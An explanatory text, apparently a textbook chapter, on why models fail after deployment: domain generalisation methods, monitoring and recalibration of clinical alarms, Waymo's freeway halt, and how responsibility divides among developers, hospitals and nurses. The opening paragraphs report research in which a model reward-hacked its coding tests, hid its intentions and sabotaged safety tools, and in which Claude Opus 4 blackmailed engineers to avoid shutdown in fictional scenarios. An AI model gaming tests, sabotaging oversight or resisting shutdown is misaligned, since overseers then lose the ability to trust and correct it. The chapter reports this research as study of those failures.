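Safety training can have the same limitation as safety testing. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of a model that learned to cheat by **reward hacking**. This means earning a high reward in training without doing the intended task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem. The model trained in real programming environments from Claude's development, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*. It also began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, which nobody had trained it to do.

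Anthropic then tried to correct the model with standard safety training based on human preferences. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, the model then behaved well in chat but continued to misbehave in programming tasks. A developer who tested it only in chat would have concluded that the training had succeeded. An agent with a misgeneralised goal can also look well trained until its situation changes.

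To prevent the problem, Anthropic changed the instructions the model received while learning to program so that they allowed reward hacking. A model rewarded for cheating against its instructions may learn to break rules in general. This method, called inoculation prompting, is meant to avoid that by permitting the cheating, so that it breaks no rule. In separate experiments, however, Anthropic found it hard to tell in advance which instructions would work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehaviour until a particular context triggers it.

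Anthropic had seen a similar gap between chat and agent tasks in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed engineers in up to 96% of runs to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* attributes this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. Such training had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat.

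When Anthropic trained the model on examples of good behaviour in scenarios very like the test, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when Anthropic rewrote the same examples to include the model's reasoning about its values. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user facing an ethical dilemma, worked equally well. These examples were far less like the test, and the model trained on them also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. Both facts make it more likely that the improvement will carry over to untested situations.

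Anthropic also varied ordinary chat exercises by adding system prompts and descriptions of tools that were never useful for the task. Mixing these with the original exercises gave a small but significant improvement in the agent scenarios.

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. But by then the company had used similar scenarios in training, so the test no longer showed how a model would behave in an unfamiliar environment. After training of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. In follow-up work, Anthropic simulated a broad range of other deployments and again found concerning behaviour.

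## Training for a new environment and monitoring after release

Anthropic improved its models' behaviour in agent tasks by changing their training examples, but it still found problems in later simulations. Developers can choose a training method that suits the environments they expect, but no method covers every change, so someone also has to monitor the model after release.

### Six training methods

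Suppose a developer has labelled data from five hospitals and wants a model for a sixth. Researchers call this task **domain generalisation**. Let $\hat R_e(f)$ be the average loss in training environment $e$, and $\hat R_g(f)$ the average loss in group $g$, which may be an environment or a kind of case, such as night images.

| Method | What it minimises | What it assumes | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
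| Pooled ERM | $\frac1E\sum_e \hat R_e(f)$, the average over all $E$ environments | Deployment resembles a mixture of the training environments | The data are varied and nobody knows what will change |
| Reweighting | $\sum_g \alpha_g \hat R_g(f)$, where $\alpha_g$ is the group's share in deployment | Only the mix of groups changes | The developer knows the new mix |
| Group DRO | $\max_g \hat R_g(f)$, the loss in the worst group | Deployment contains the same groups, in any mix | The mix is unknown, or no group may be badly served |
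| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | $\sum_e \hat R_e(w\circ\Phi)$, where the classifier $w$ must be the best one for the features $\Phi$ in every environment | Some features predict the outcome in the same way everywhere | The environments differ in the suspected shortcut, and one can be spared for testing |
| Broad pretraining | Loss on a huge general collection, then loss on the task | The collection includes something like the deployment environment | Task data are scarce and the inputs are ordinary text or images |
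| Local retraining | $\hat R_Q(f)$, the loss on labelled cases from deployment | The deployment environment stays much the same | Local labels are available |

Reweighting uses the importance weights described earlier. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the worst group's loss. It doesn't require knowing the mix of groups in deployment, because the average loss over any mix can't exceed the worst group's loss. In practice, the training program keeps raising the weight of the groups with the largest losses.

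In the two-cue example, the shortcut is right in 950 of the 1,000 training cases and wrong in 50. If the developer splits the cases into these two groups, the shortcut has an error of 0% in the large group and 100% in the small one, while the stable cue has an error of 20% in both. Group DRO therefore selects the stable cue. Reweighting the groups equally does too, since the shortcut's weighted error is then 50%, compared with 20% for the stable cue. But the developer must already know the shortcut to form the groups, and equal weighting puts half of the total weight on 50 cases.

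IRM reached 66.9% accuracy on the coloured digits. Colour was a more reliable cue in one training group than in the other, so the best probability to assign after seeing red differs between the groups. No single classifier that uses colour is best in both, and IRM should therefore ignore colour and rely on shape.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

By 2020 researchers had published more than thirty algorithms for domain generalisation, but they had used different networks and chosen their settings in different ways. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared ERM with eight of these algorithms under equal conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven image collections, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, each time leaving out one environment and testing on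 it. Average accuracy was 67.0% for ERM, 67.2% for the best alternative, 66.0% for IRM and 65.5% for group DRO. However they chose the settings, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point.

How Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings did matter on the coloured digits. When they used data from the training environments, IRM averaged 51.8% accuracy and ERM 52.0%. When they used data from the test environment, IRM reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. IRM can therefore work, but a developer without data from the new environment may not find the settings it needs.

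Their version of ERM also beat the earlier published results. They attribute this to a larger network, careful tuning and **data augmentation**, which alters training images at random, for example by removing the colour. Augmentation can remove a shortcut if the developer happens to alter the feature that the shortcut depends on.

*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) improved ordinary training further by training for longer, putting the data used for choosing settings back into the training set, starting from a better pretrained network and averaging the network's weights over the course of training. On five of the DomainBed collections, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 68.9%, compared with 68.1% for the best earlier method. Averaging mattered most, since accuracy fell to 65.9% without it.

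Most studies from 2026 found that ERM is hard to beat. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026), no training objective significantly beat ERM at recognising activities from a phone's motion sensors, and several did significantly worse in one of the two settings tested. ERM++ came closest, with an average gain of 0.8 points that could be due to chance.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, tested methods for data that combine several kinds of signal, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks, including some trained on the test environment itself to show what was possible:

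| Task | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in a new kitchen | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Motor faults under new operating conditions | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Sentiment in a new collection of videos | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains over ERM marginal and say that no method wins consistently. This summary is a little harsh, although the best method for kitchens did fall slightly below ERM on motors. With several training environments, a method called MOOSA had higher average accuracy than ERM in all ten combinations of task and signals, by 1 to 8 points. MOOSA also trains the network to predict one kind of signal from another, and a developer with this kind of data should probably try it. Training on the test environment still gives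 accuracy 6 to 22 points higher than the best specialised method.

Many methods try to make the network's internal description of an input look the same in every environment. In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues found two reasons why these methods work less well than hoped. On coloured digits, most methods made the descriptions similar only in the training environments. On tissue slides, the descriptions also became more similar for new hospitals, but they lost information needed for the diagnosis.

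Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, report better results than earlier methods when both the frequency and appearance of classes change. Their method moves examples of the same class from different environments closer together in the network's internal space. They justify it with an upper limit on the distance between environments, but this limit includes the largest distance possible in that space, so it would hold even if the method did nothing. The case for the method therefore depends on the test results.

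### When the environment should be an input

Pooled ERM fits one rule for use in every environment. Such a rule exists in DomainBed's natural collections, because a dog has the same label in a photograph as in a sketch. Under concept shift, the best answer for the same input differs between environments, so a model given information about the environment can do better.

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, calculate how much better. Let $f_{\text{pool}}$ be the best rule that sees only the input and $f_{\text{info}}$ the best rule that also sees a description of the environment. Let $\gamma$ be the gap between the probabilities of the informed rule's two most likely answers. Then

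$$\mathbb E\big[\gamma\,\mathbf 1\{f_{\text{pool}}\ne f_{\text{info}}\}\big]\;\le\;R(f_{\text{pool}})-R(f_{\text{info}})\;\le\;\Pr\big[f_{\text{pool}}\ne f_{\text{info}}\big]$$

Suppose a service has equally many users in two regions. For 30% of sentences, 90% of people in one region find the sentence rude and 90% in the other do not. On these sentences, a rule that ignores the region is wrong 50% of the time and one that uses it is wrong 10% of the time, so knowing the region lowers the overall error rate by 0.3 × 40 = 12 percentage points. In the formula, the rules disagree in 15% of cases and $\gamma$ is 0.8, so the gain is between 12 and 15 points. If the same rule is best in every environment, the two rules never disagree and the gain is zero.

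The experiments fit this pattern. Adding a description of the image style raised accuracy on photographs and drawings from 95.0% to 95.4% with a small network but did not raise it with a large one. When the task was to predict a product review's star rating, adding other reviews by the same person raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%.

In a third experiment, the model predicted how a particular person would rate the sentiment of a sentence. Adding that person's demographic profile raised accuracy from 49.1% to 90.5%. Demographics are unlikely to explain such a large gain, especially since another method with the same profiles reached only 54.2%. If some people appear in both the training and the test data, a detailed profile could identify them, which would be leakage.

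This advice is compatible with the pneumonia study, where a network did badly in Indiana because it had learned to recognise the hospital. A hospital's name is useless in a hospital the model has never seen, but a description such as the scanner type or the patients' age range can still help, provided the training hospitals vary enough for the model to learn the effect of these features.

### Groups that reappear in deployment

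DomainBed is also a poor setting for group DRO, because the method assumes that the test data is a different mix of the training groups, and each DomainBed test environment is new. This assumption holds in Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds. Of its 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land and 184 a landbird on water. The test images contain the same four groups, with many more of these rare combinations.

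Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looked for the rare cases without using group labels. The idea is that a fully trained network handles common cases with a shared rule, such as "water means waterbird", and memorises the exceptions one by one. Memorised answers should be fragile. Kumar blurred every training image and marked those for which the network's answer changed. This picked out about 70% of the two rare groups, compared with 7.3% and 3.5% of the common ones. Kumar then trained again with extra weight on the marked images:

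| | Average accuracy | Accuracy in the worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM | 85.8% | 57.3% |
| Reweighting with marked images | 88.9% | 80.8% |
| Reweighting with true group labels | 92.3% | 85.8% |

Nearly two thirds of the marked images came from the common groups, but giving them extra weight did little harm. The result comes from one collection and one training run per method, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur. A developer would also need some group labels to check whether the worst group had improved.

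Collecting different data can make such corrections unnecessary. Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that pooled ERM does well when the training environments differ enough. In their example, $z_1$ is a cause of the outcome $y$, and $z_2$ is a copy of $y$ with added noise:

$$y=\gamma z_1+\varepsilon_1,\qquad z_2=y+\varepsilon_2$$

If $\varepsilon_1$ has variance 1 and $\varepsilon_2$ has average variance $\bar c$ across the environments, pooled ERM gives $z_2$ a weight of $1/(1+\bar c)$. With three environments and variances of 1, 2 and 3, the weight is 0.33. With thirty environments and variances from 1 to 30, it is 0.06, so the model relies almost entirely on the cause.

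However, the weight depends only on the average noise, so a single environment with a variance of 15.5 would give the same 0.06 without any shift. In this example, ERM gives the shortcut little weight because the shortcut is often unreliable in the training data, and varying the environments is one way to make it unreliable. A developer who suspects a shortcut should therefore look for cases where it fails, as the researchers did when they moved the coin in a few CoinRun levels.

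### Pretrained models and familiar tests

The pretrained network can matter more than the training objective. Teterwak and colleagues trained networks of the same type with ERM++ and measured an average accuracy of 65.3% with ImageNet pretraining and 76.9% with CLIP, a model trained to match 400 million web images with their captions.

Critics object that such a model may already have seen the supposedly new environment. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) examined LAION, a public collection of web images often used to train models like CLIP. At least 7.9% of its images, or 16 million, were drawings, paintings and similar renditions, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's. Earlier researchers had removed near-copies of test images from the training data and found that CLIP still did well, but millions of other drawings remained.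 When Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained CLIP models on 57 million natural photographs alone, they did noticeably worse on drawings. The researchers conclude that training on web data creates an illusion of generalisation.

Teterwak and colleagues had found similar signs. In 200-image samples from three DomainBed collections, 7.5% to 9% of the images had near-exact copies in LAION. Without further training, CLIP scored 57.7% to 96.1% on these collections, but only 23.1% on wildlife camera images and 19.7% on satellite images, whose samples had no such copies. Copies explain only part of the difference, because CLIP also scored 82.4% on a collection of ordinary photographs whose sample had none.

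*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) proposes splitting test images by how well the pretrained model already matches them to their labels, and reporting results for the two groups separately. This is sensible, but many of the images with the lowest match have wrong labels and need to be removed first.

The critics are right about what the tests prove, but pretraining can still be useful. A company that wants to classify drawings benefits from a model trained on 16 million of them. A hospital with a new type of scanner can't expect the same benefit, because its scans are probably not on the web. Pretraining can still help with unusual images. On satellite images, ERM++ scored 54.8% when it started from DINOv2, another broadly pretrained model, but 48.2% from CLIP and 48.1% from an older network pretrained on ImageNet.

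### Retraining on local data

The best evidence for local retraining is the last column of the table from Dong and colleagues. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz make the same point about their own field, arguing that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would start by labelling some.

A deployer with few labels can adjust the developer's model slightly, as Epic's second sepsis model allows. With more labels, it can fit a new model. In either case, it should set aside some recent local cases for testing, because the resulting model has its own error rate and results from other hospitals no longer apply directly.

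Local retraining can also make a model perform worse when conditions change again. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) found that after further training on ImageNet, CLIP did worse on collections that differed more from ImageNet. Teterwak and colleagues give the example of a network that trains on photographs, then on sketches, and loses what it learned from the photographs. A hospital that tunes a model to its current scanner should therefore keep the general version and compare the two when it buys a new scanner.

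The labels may also have changed. If an earlier alarm led doctors to treat patients in time, the records show high-risk patients who stayed well. A model retrained on these records may learn that such patients are safe without treatment.

### Release in stages

A deployer can limit the harm from an unexpected failure by starting small. A hospital might first run a sepsis alarm silently, so that the software records its scores but nobody sees them. Because the alarm can't affect care at this stage, the hospital can measure its error by comparing the scores with patients' outcomes. To learn how nurses respond, the hospital can then turn on the alarm in one or two wards before adding more. If it chooses the early wards at random, it can also compare their patients with those on the remaining wards.

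The size of each stage limits how rare a failure it can detect. By the rule of three, a stage needs about 300 cases for a 95% chance of including a failure that happens once in 100 cases, and about 30,000 for one that happens once in 10,000. A stage also provides little evidence about conditions it did not include. A month on a quiet surgical ward is poor preparation for the emergency department, so deployment should start small again for each new kind of patient or place.

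### Detecting a change

Suppose a model had an error rate of 5% when the hospital released it, and the hospital wants to know if the rate reaches 7%. Staff check the correct answers for $n$ random cases and count the errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, they need

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.05\times0.95}+0.842\sqrt{0.07\times0.93}}{0.07-0.05}\right)^2\approx 820$$

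The figures 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% chance of a false alarm and the 80% chance of detecting the rise. With 820 cases, staff expect 41 errors if the error rate is still 5% and 57 if it has risen to 7%. They should raise the alarm at 52 errors.

| Rise in error rate from 5% to | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|
| 6% | 3,100 |
| 7% | 820 |
| 10% | 150 |

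If staff can check 40 cases a week, 820 cases take about 20 weeks. A hospital that uses the model on 1,000 patients a week would make about 400 extra errors in that time. Checking 200 cases a week cuts the delay to about four weeks and the extra errors to about 80. The calculation also assumes that the original 5% error rate is exact. If that rate was also estimated from a sample, each sample needs about 1,740 cases.

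Repeating the test raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital that runs it every month for two years, on fresh cases each time, has a 71% chance of at least one. To keep that chance at 5% over the whole period, each test needs a stricter limit and about 1,800 cases.

Staff can detect changes in the inputs sooner because they don't have to wait for outcomes. An emergency department with 400 visits a day could detect a rise in missing blood counts from 5% to 7% in about two days. Staff can also track delays in results, the distribution of the model's scores and how often it raises an alarm. To detect less obvious changes, they can train a classifier to distinguish last month's inputs from this month's, as in the estimate of $D$.

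With enough data, such tests also detect changes that don't matter. About 1.2 million cases are enough to detect a rise in missing values from 5.00% to 5.05%. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how large a change is worth investigating. It also needs to keep checking outcomes, since concept shift may leave the inputs unchanged.

### Four clinical systems after release

Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after release. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. Besides AUROC, the study measured calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match what happens. If $p$ is the predicted probability and $q$ the actual frequency among patients who receive that prediction, analysts fit

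$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a+b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Perfect calibration means an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. Cells with three figures show the results before release, in the first six months after release, and after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Delay before outcomes are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
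| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D: bad outcomes predicted from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

In A and B, calibration worsened clearly in the first six months while the AUROC hardly changed. Staff who watched only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The pattern is weaker in D, where the AUROC fell early and ended 0.07 lower.

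Worse calibration was associated with more missing inputs and data that arrived later, but had little association with changes in patients' demographics. In A and B, the inputs most often missing were recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. These problems appeared before or alongside the loss of calibration, and staff could have seen them immediately. But many things change over two years, so the association does not prove that missing data caused the decline.

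The alarms may also have contributed to the apparent decline, since a warning can look like a false alarm if staff act on it and prevent the outcome. Kopanitsa acknowledges this problem. The AUROC fell least in C, which may be relevant because a decision aid is less likely to change whether a patient has a disease than whether a patient deteriorates. However, the frequency of the outcome stayed nearly constant in A and B, which is evidence against a large effect of this kind.

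### Recalibration and repair

If a model still ranks patients well but its probabilities are wrong, staff can correct them by fitting $a$ and $b$ on recent cases and replacing each $p$ with the resulting $q$. For system A after the first six months, $b$ was 0.71 and $a$ was −0.36. If Kopanitsa fitted the two together, a prediction of 70% should become 56%, and one of 3% should become 5.6%. At the 4.8% threshold from the earlier sepsis example, a patient with a prediction of 3% would get an alarm only after the correction.

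This needs far fewer labels than retraining, because there are only two numbers to estimate. When the only change is label shift, staff need just the old and new prevalence. For a model that moves from a clinic with 10% prevalence to a screening programme with 1%, they multiply the odds of each prediction by

$$\frac{0.01/0.99}{0.10/0.90}\approx 0.09$$

A prediction of 50%, or odds of 1, then becomes about 8%.

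Recalibration does not change how the model ranks patients, so it cannot raise system A's AUROC from 0.78 back to 0.82. If the model does worse because laboratory results arrive late, the hospital should fix the delay. Retraining on the incomplete data might help for a while, but the new model would be wrong once the delay was fixed.

### Rules for withdrawal

Kopanitsa recommends deciding before release how to respond to each warning sign. The responses range from an investigation to permanent withdrawal, with a new threshold, recalibration and suspension in between. Some should come before the outcomes are known. Kopanitsa did not ask clinicians how much decline they would tolerate, so the study gives no numerical limits. A hospital has to set its own limits, and some of them may also help it meet its legal duty to monitor.

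For the sepsis alarm, the rules might be:

- If more than 10% of blood counts are missing for a day, the alarm shows a warning and an engineer investigates.
- If staff find 52 or more errors among 820 checked cases, the hospital stops expanding the system and recalibrates or retrains it.
- If the alarm fails to score any patients on a ward for an hour, that ward returns to its previous procedure.
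- If a failure contributes to a death, a named doctor can suspend the system without waiting for a statistical test.

Writing the rules beforehand matters for the same reason as choosing a metric before seeing the results. Once a hospital has paid for a system and staff depend on it, people can find a plausible excuse for almost any bad month. The rules should also specify what replaces the model, because withdrawing it only helps if the replacement is safer. The hospital has to keep nurses in practice at their old checks. If they have stopped doing them, switching off the alarm may do more harm than keeping one that has become slightly worse.

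### Waymo's freeway halt

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways. Several had driven into a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued to give rides on city streets.

The company's overall record was very good. Waymo reports that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

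The company's crash rate is an average over all driving, so it is almost no evidence of how safe the cars are in freeway construction zones. Suppose one mile in 10,000 passes through such a closure. Even if the cars crashed a hundred times as often there as elsewhere, their overall crash rate would rise by only about 1%. The cars had also entered the closure without crashing, so a count of injuries would have missed the failure. It is fair to object that a halt sends passengers back to human drivers, who crash more often, but this would be a strong argument only if the company's record came from construction zones.

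Stopping freeway rides while continuing in the city was reasonable because it removed the cars from the environment where they had failed and kept them where most of the evidence was favorable. More ordinary miles would be weak evidence for letting the cars back onto freeways. If the cars got through 300 varied test closures without a failure, their failure rate would be below about 1% with 95% confidence, as long as the test closures resembled the ones road crews set up.

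## How responsibility divides among developers, deployers and users

Waymo develops its driving software and also runs the taxis that use it, so when its cars entered a closed stretch of freeway, there was little doubt which company was responsible. Responsibility for a hospital alarm is harder to assign. One company builds the model, a hospital switches it on and a nurse decides whether to act on the alarm, so after a death each can blame the other two.

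Being responsible for a harm can mean being at fault, owing the victims an explanation, or owing them compensation. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses "accountable" for those who must answer for a harm and "liable" for those who must compensate the victims. These can be different parties, as when a hospital owes a family an explanation for a mistake that only its supplier could have avoided, and the supplier should pay the compensation.

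### Grounds for holding someone responsible

Five facts about a party help to decide how far it should answer for a model that passed its tests and then failed in use. With a hospital alarm, they usually look like this:

| | Developer | Deployer (hospital) | User (nurse) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew the training environment | Yes | Only what the developer disclosed | No |
| Knew the deployment environment | In outline | Yes | A few patients at a time |
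| Could have tested the model | On its own data and at partner hospitals | On its own patients | No |
| Could have stopped it | By withdrawing the product | By switching it off | Only by disregarding a score |
| Gained from it | Sales | Savings and better care | Some help with the work |

Knowledge and control matter because it is unfair to blame people for something they could neither foresee nor prevent. The ability to test matters because not knowing is a poor excuse for someone who could easily have found out. Gain matters when nobody is at fault, because it seems fairer for those who benefit from an alarm to bear the loss when a patient dies after a missed case than for the patient's family to bear it alone. Profiting from the alarm does not make a company guilty of every such death.

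The developer knows the training distribution $P$ and the hospital knows the deployment distribution $Q$, so neither can judge alone how much $P$ and $Q$ differ. Many of their duties therefore consist of passing on information.

### The duties of each party

The developer should state what the model is for, which patients its data came from, which patients were missing, and what error it measured overall and by group. It should also explain how it chose the default threshold. The developer can do all of this without knowing anything about the customer's hospital. Because it hears from every customer, it should also warn all of them when the model fails at one.

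The hospital should check whether its patients match the developer's description, test the model on them, set the threshold, monitor the results, and be ready to switch the alarm off. Nurses should follow the instructions, override the score when the patient's condition contradicts it, and report failures.

Each of these duties depends on someone else doing theirs. A hospital can't compare its patients with a population the developer hasn't described. A nurse can't sensibly override a score without time to examine the patient and permission to disagree with the software. If a party lacks the means to do its duty, much of the responsibility goes back to whoever should have provided them.

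Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, arrives at a similar division by listing the human decisions behind an AI system: choosing its objective, training it, deploying it, using it and looking after it once it is in use. For each decision, Hilbert asks whether the conduct was the party's own, whether it contributed to a foreseeable harm, and how large the party's share of responsibility should be. Hilbert assigns the last task to "end user, consumer, operator" together. This grouping is too coarse for a hospital alarm, because a hospital with everyone's records can notice that the alarm has begun to miss an extra tenth of all cases, while a nurse with six patients can't.

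### One alarm and three causes

Suppose a company sells a sepsis alarm to a general hospital where 200 patients a year develop sepsis, half of them over 80. The company advertises that the alarm catches 80% of cases. That was true in the hospitals that supplied its data, but the company does not mention that those hospitals treated hardly anyone over 80. In the new hospital, the alarm catches 80 of the 100 younger patients with sepsis but only 50 of the 100 older ones.

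The hospital also keeps the default threshold, which the company chose for wards where sepsis was five times as common. The result is 980 false alarms a year and 130 correct ones, so only about one alarm in nine is correct. Nurses answer 60% of alarms promptly. This is what happens to the 200 patients:

| | Patients |
|---|---|
| The alarm sounds and a nurse comes promptly | 78 |
| The alarm sounds and nobody comes promptly | 52 |
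| No alarm, as expected from the advertised 80% | 40 |
| No alarm, extra misses among patients over 80 | 30 |

Suppose a company sells a hospital a sepsis alarm without disclosing a known gap in the patient population used to train it, and an 84-year-old dies of sepsis without an alarm. Most of the responsibility lies with the company, which could have disclosed the gap in one sentence. The nurse had no alarm to answer, and the hospital had bought a product with good test results. The company says it always expected the alarm to miss one case in five. At that rate, it would have missed 20 of the 100 older patients with sepsis, but it missed 50. The chance that this patient would have had an alarm if the product had worked as advertised is therefore about 30/50, or 60%.

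The hospital keeps some of the responsibility because it could have run the alarm silently for three months first. In that time it would have seen about 25 older patients with sepsis, and the alarm would have caught 12 or 13 of them instead of the expected 20. If the company had disclosed the gap and the hospital had relied on the alarm for patients over 80 anyway, nearly all of the responsibility would be the hospital's.

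Suppose a higher threshold would reduce the correct alarms from 130 to 110 and the false ones from 980 to 330. One alarm in four would then be correct. If nurses answered 90% of these more credible alarms, they would reach 99 patients promptly instead of 78, even though the alarm would detect fewer cases. Only the hospital had the records to work this out, so it is mainly responsible for the failure to adjust the threshold. The company shares some responsibility if its manual called the default suitable for any ward, and much more if the software did not let the hospital change it.

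Suppose a patient dies after a nurse silences an alarm. The investigation begins with the nurse, whose name is in the log. But eight of every nine alarms in that log were false, and the nurse could not change the alarm threshold or the number of staff on the ward. If the hospital had kept this log for a year without acting on it, the hospital bears most of the responsibility. The nurse would bear more of it if the patient was visibly very ill, or if other nurses on the ward were checking their patients despite the false alarms.

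### Many hands

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four obstacles to holding anyone accountable for harm done by computers. The first, "many hands", is that so many people contribute to a complex system that those who acted just before a failure may not have made the important decisions, as was the case with the nurse in the example. The other three are treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

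Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, argue that machine learning has made all four worse. One group may define the task, another collect the data and a third choose the model, often starting from a network that another company trained for general use. But they call tracing a harm through these stages a solvable technical problem. The alarm example supports this view. An investigator would need to know the ages of the patients in the training data, the history of the threshold setting, and which alarms nurses answered. If the company and the hospital keep these records, the number of contributors is much less of an excuse.

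Even perfect records would not establish each contributor's exact share of responsibility. Correcting only the company's failure, so that the alarm worked equally well on older patients, would have let nurses reach 96 patients instead of 78, a gain of 18. Correcting only the threshold would have gained 21. Correcting both would have gained about 44, five more than the sum, because better detection helps more when nurses answer the alarms. There is no uniquely correct way to divide those five patients between the company and the hospital. Hilbert accepts that some contributions can't be separated and points to the long-standing legal rule of joint liability, under which the victim can claim the whole loss from any one of those responsible. The parties then have to settle the shares among themselves, but the victim doesn't have to wait for them to agree.

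The obstacle of inevitable bugs takes a new form in machine learning, because every useful model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy in tests. If it is equally accurate in deployment, the developers can dismiss each missed tumour as one of the expected 6% of errors. If accuracy falls well below 94%, they can blame a bug, although the cause may be negligence or distribution shift. Cooper and colleagues reply that people chose the model and decided that 94% was good enough, so the error rate is not a natural property of the system.

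The company in the example used the first excuse when it said it had always expected to miss one case in five. Counting the misses by age was enough to refute that excuse. A developer who wants to rely on an advertised error rate should therefore have to show that the rate held for patients like the victim.

### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that even complete records would not always settle who is responsible. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines will do harm for which we cannot justly hold anyone responsible. Responsibility requires control, and control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual transfers control from the maker to the operator by stating how the machine will behave. If a candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, the owner is responsible,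 but if it explodes, the maker is. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, so its maker can't describe that behaviour fully in a manual. Without that description, the operator lacks control too.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. Another is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no pathologist. Matthias thinks statistics do not settle who is responsible for an error, because even if 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, a given lift can still make one.

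This is too pessimistic about the hospital alarm. Anyone with test results by age could have predicted that it would miss about half of the older patients, though not that it would miss one particular 84-year-old. The hospital was deciding for all its patients at once, so the rate was what it needed to know. In a footnote, Matthias allows that the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, which is close to what the alarm company did.

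Matthias also assumes that society cannot do without learning machines. That may be true in general, but a hospital can do without a sepsis alarm, so whoever chose to use one can be held responsible for that choice. His argument is stronger for machines that continue to learn during use, because their makers' test results may no longer apply.

A smaller gap in responsibility would remain even if the company had disclosed everything and the hospital had checked it. The alarm would still have missed about 40 patients a year, perhaps through nobody's fault. Matthias notes that society already spreads the cost of such accidents through taxes and insurance. Hilbert mentions the American fund for vaccine injuries as a model. A tax on every dose pays for the fund, and roughly 60% of its awards are settlements, which the government pays without deciding whether the vaccine caused the injury. A small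 charge on every alarm sold could compensate patients in the same way.

### Too many responsible people

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) groups the replies to Matthias by how serious they think the responsibility gap is. "Fatalists" think nothing can close it, "deflationists" think existing institutions can cope with it, and others propose new kinds of responsibility. Twenty years after Matthias, Kiener argued in *AI and Responsibility* that AI accidents have too many responsible people rather than too few.

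Kiener's argument begins with a lorry driver who kills a child through pure bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous of him to say the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the parents an account of what happened, even if he can only say that he took care and failed. On this view, people must answer for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind, whether or not they were at fault.

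In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer named Carol writes software for a driverless car. The software speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. The car speeds up in fog, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, and both Carol and Dan must answer for it. Adding a third contributor would not excuse either of them, because each person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it.

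Kiener and Matthias disagree less than they appear to, because Matthias asks when blame or liability would be just, while Kiener asks who owes an explanation. Kiener's answer is better for the family of the 84-year-old, since the company could no longer reply only that it expected some misses. But a duty to explain does not settle who pays. The duty also applies to the nurse, whom a family or a reporter can find much more easily than the engineer who assembled the training data.

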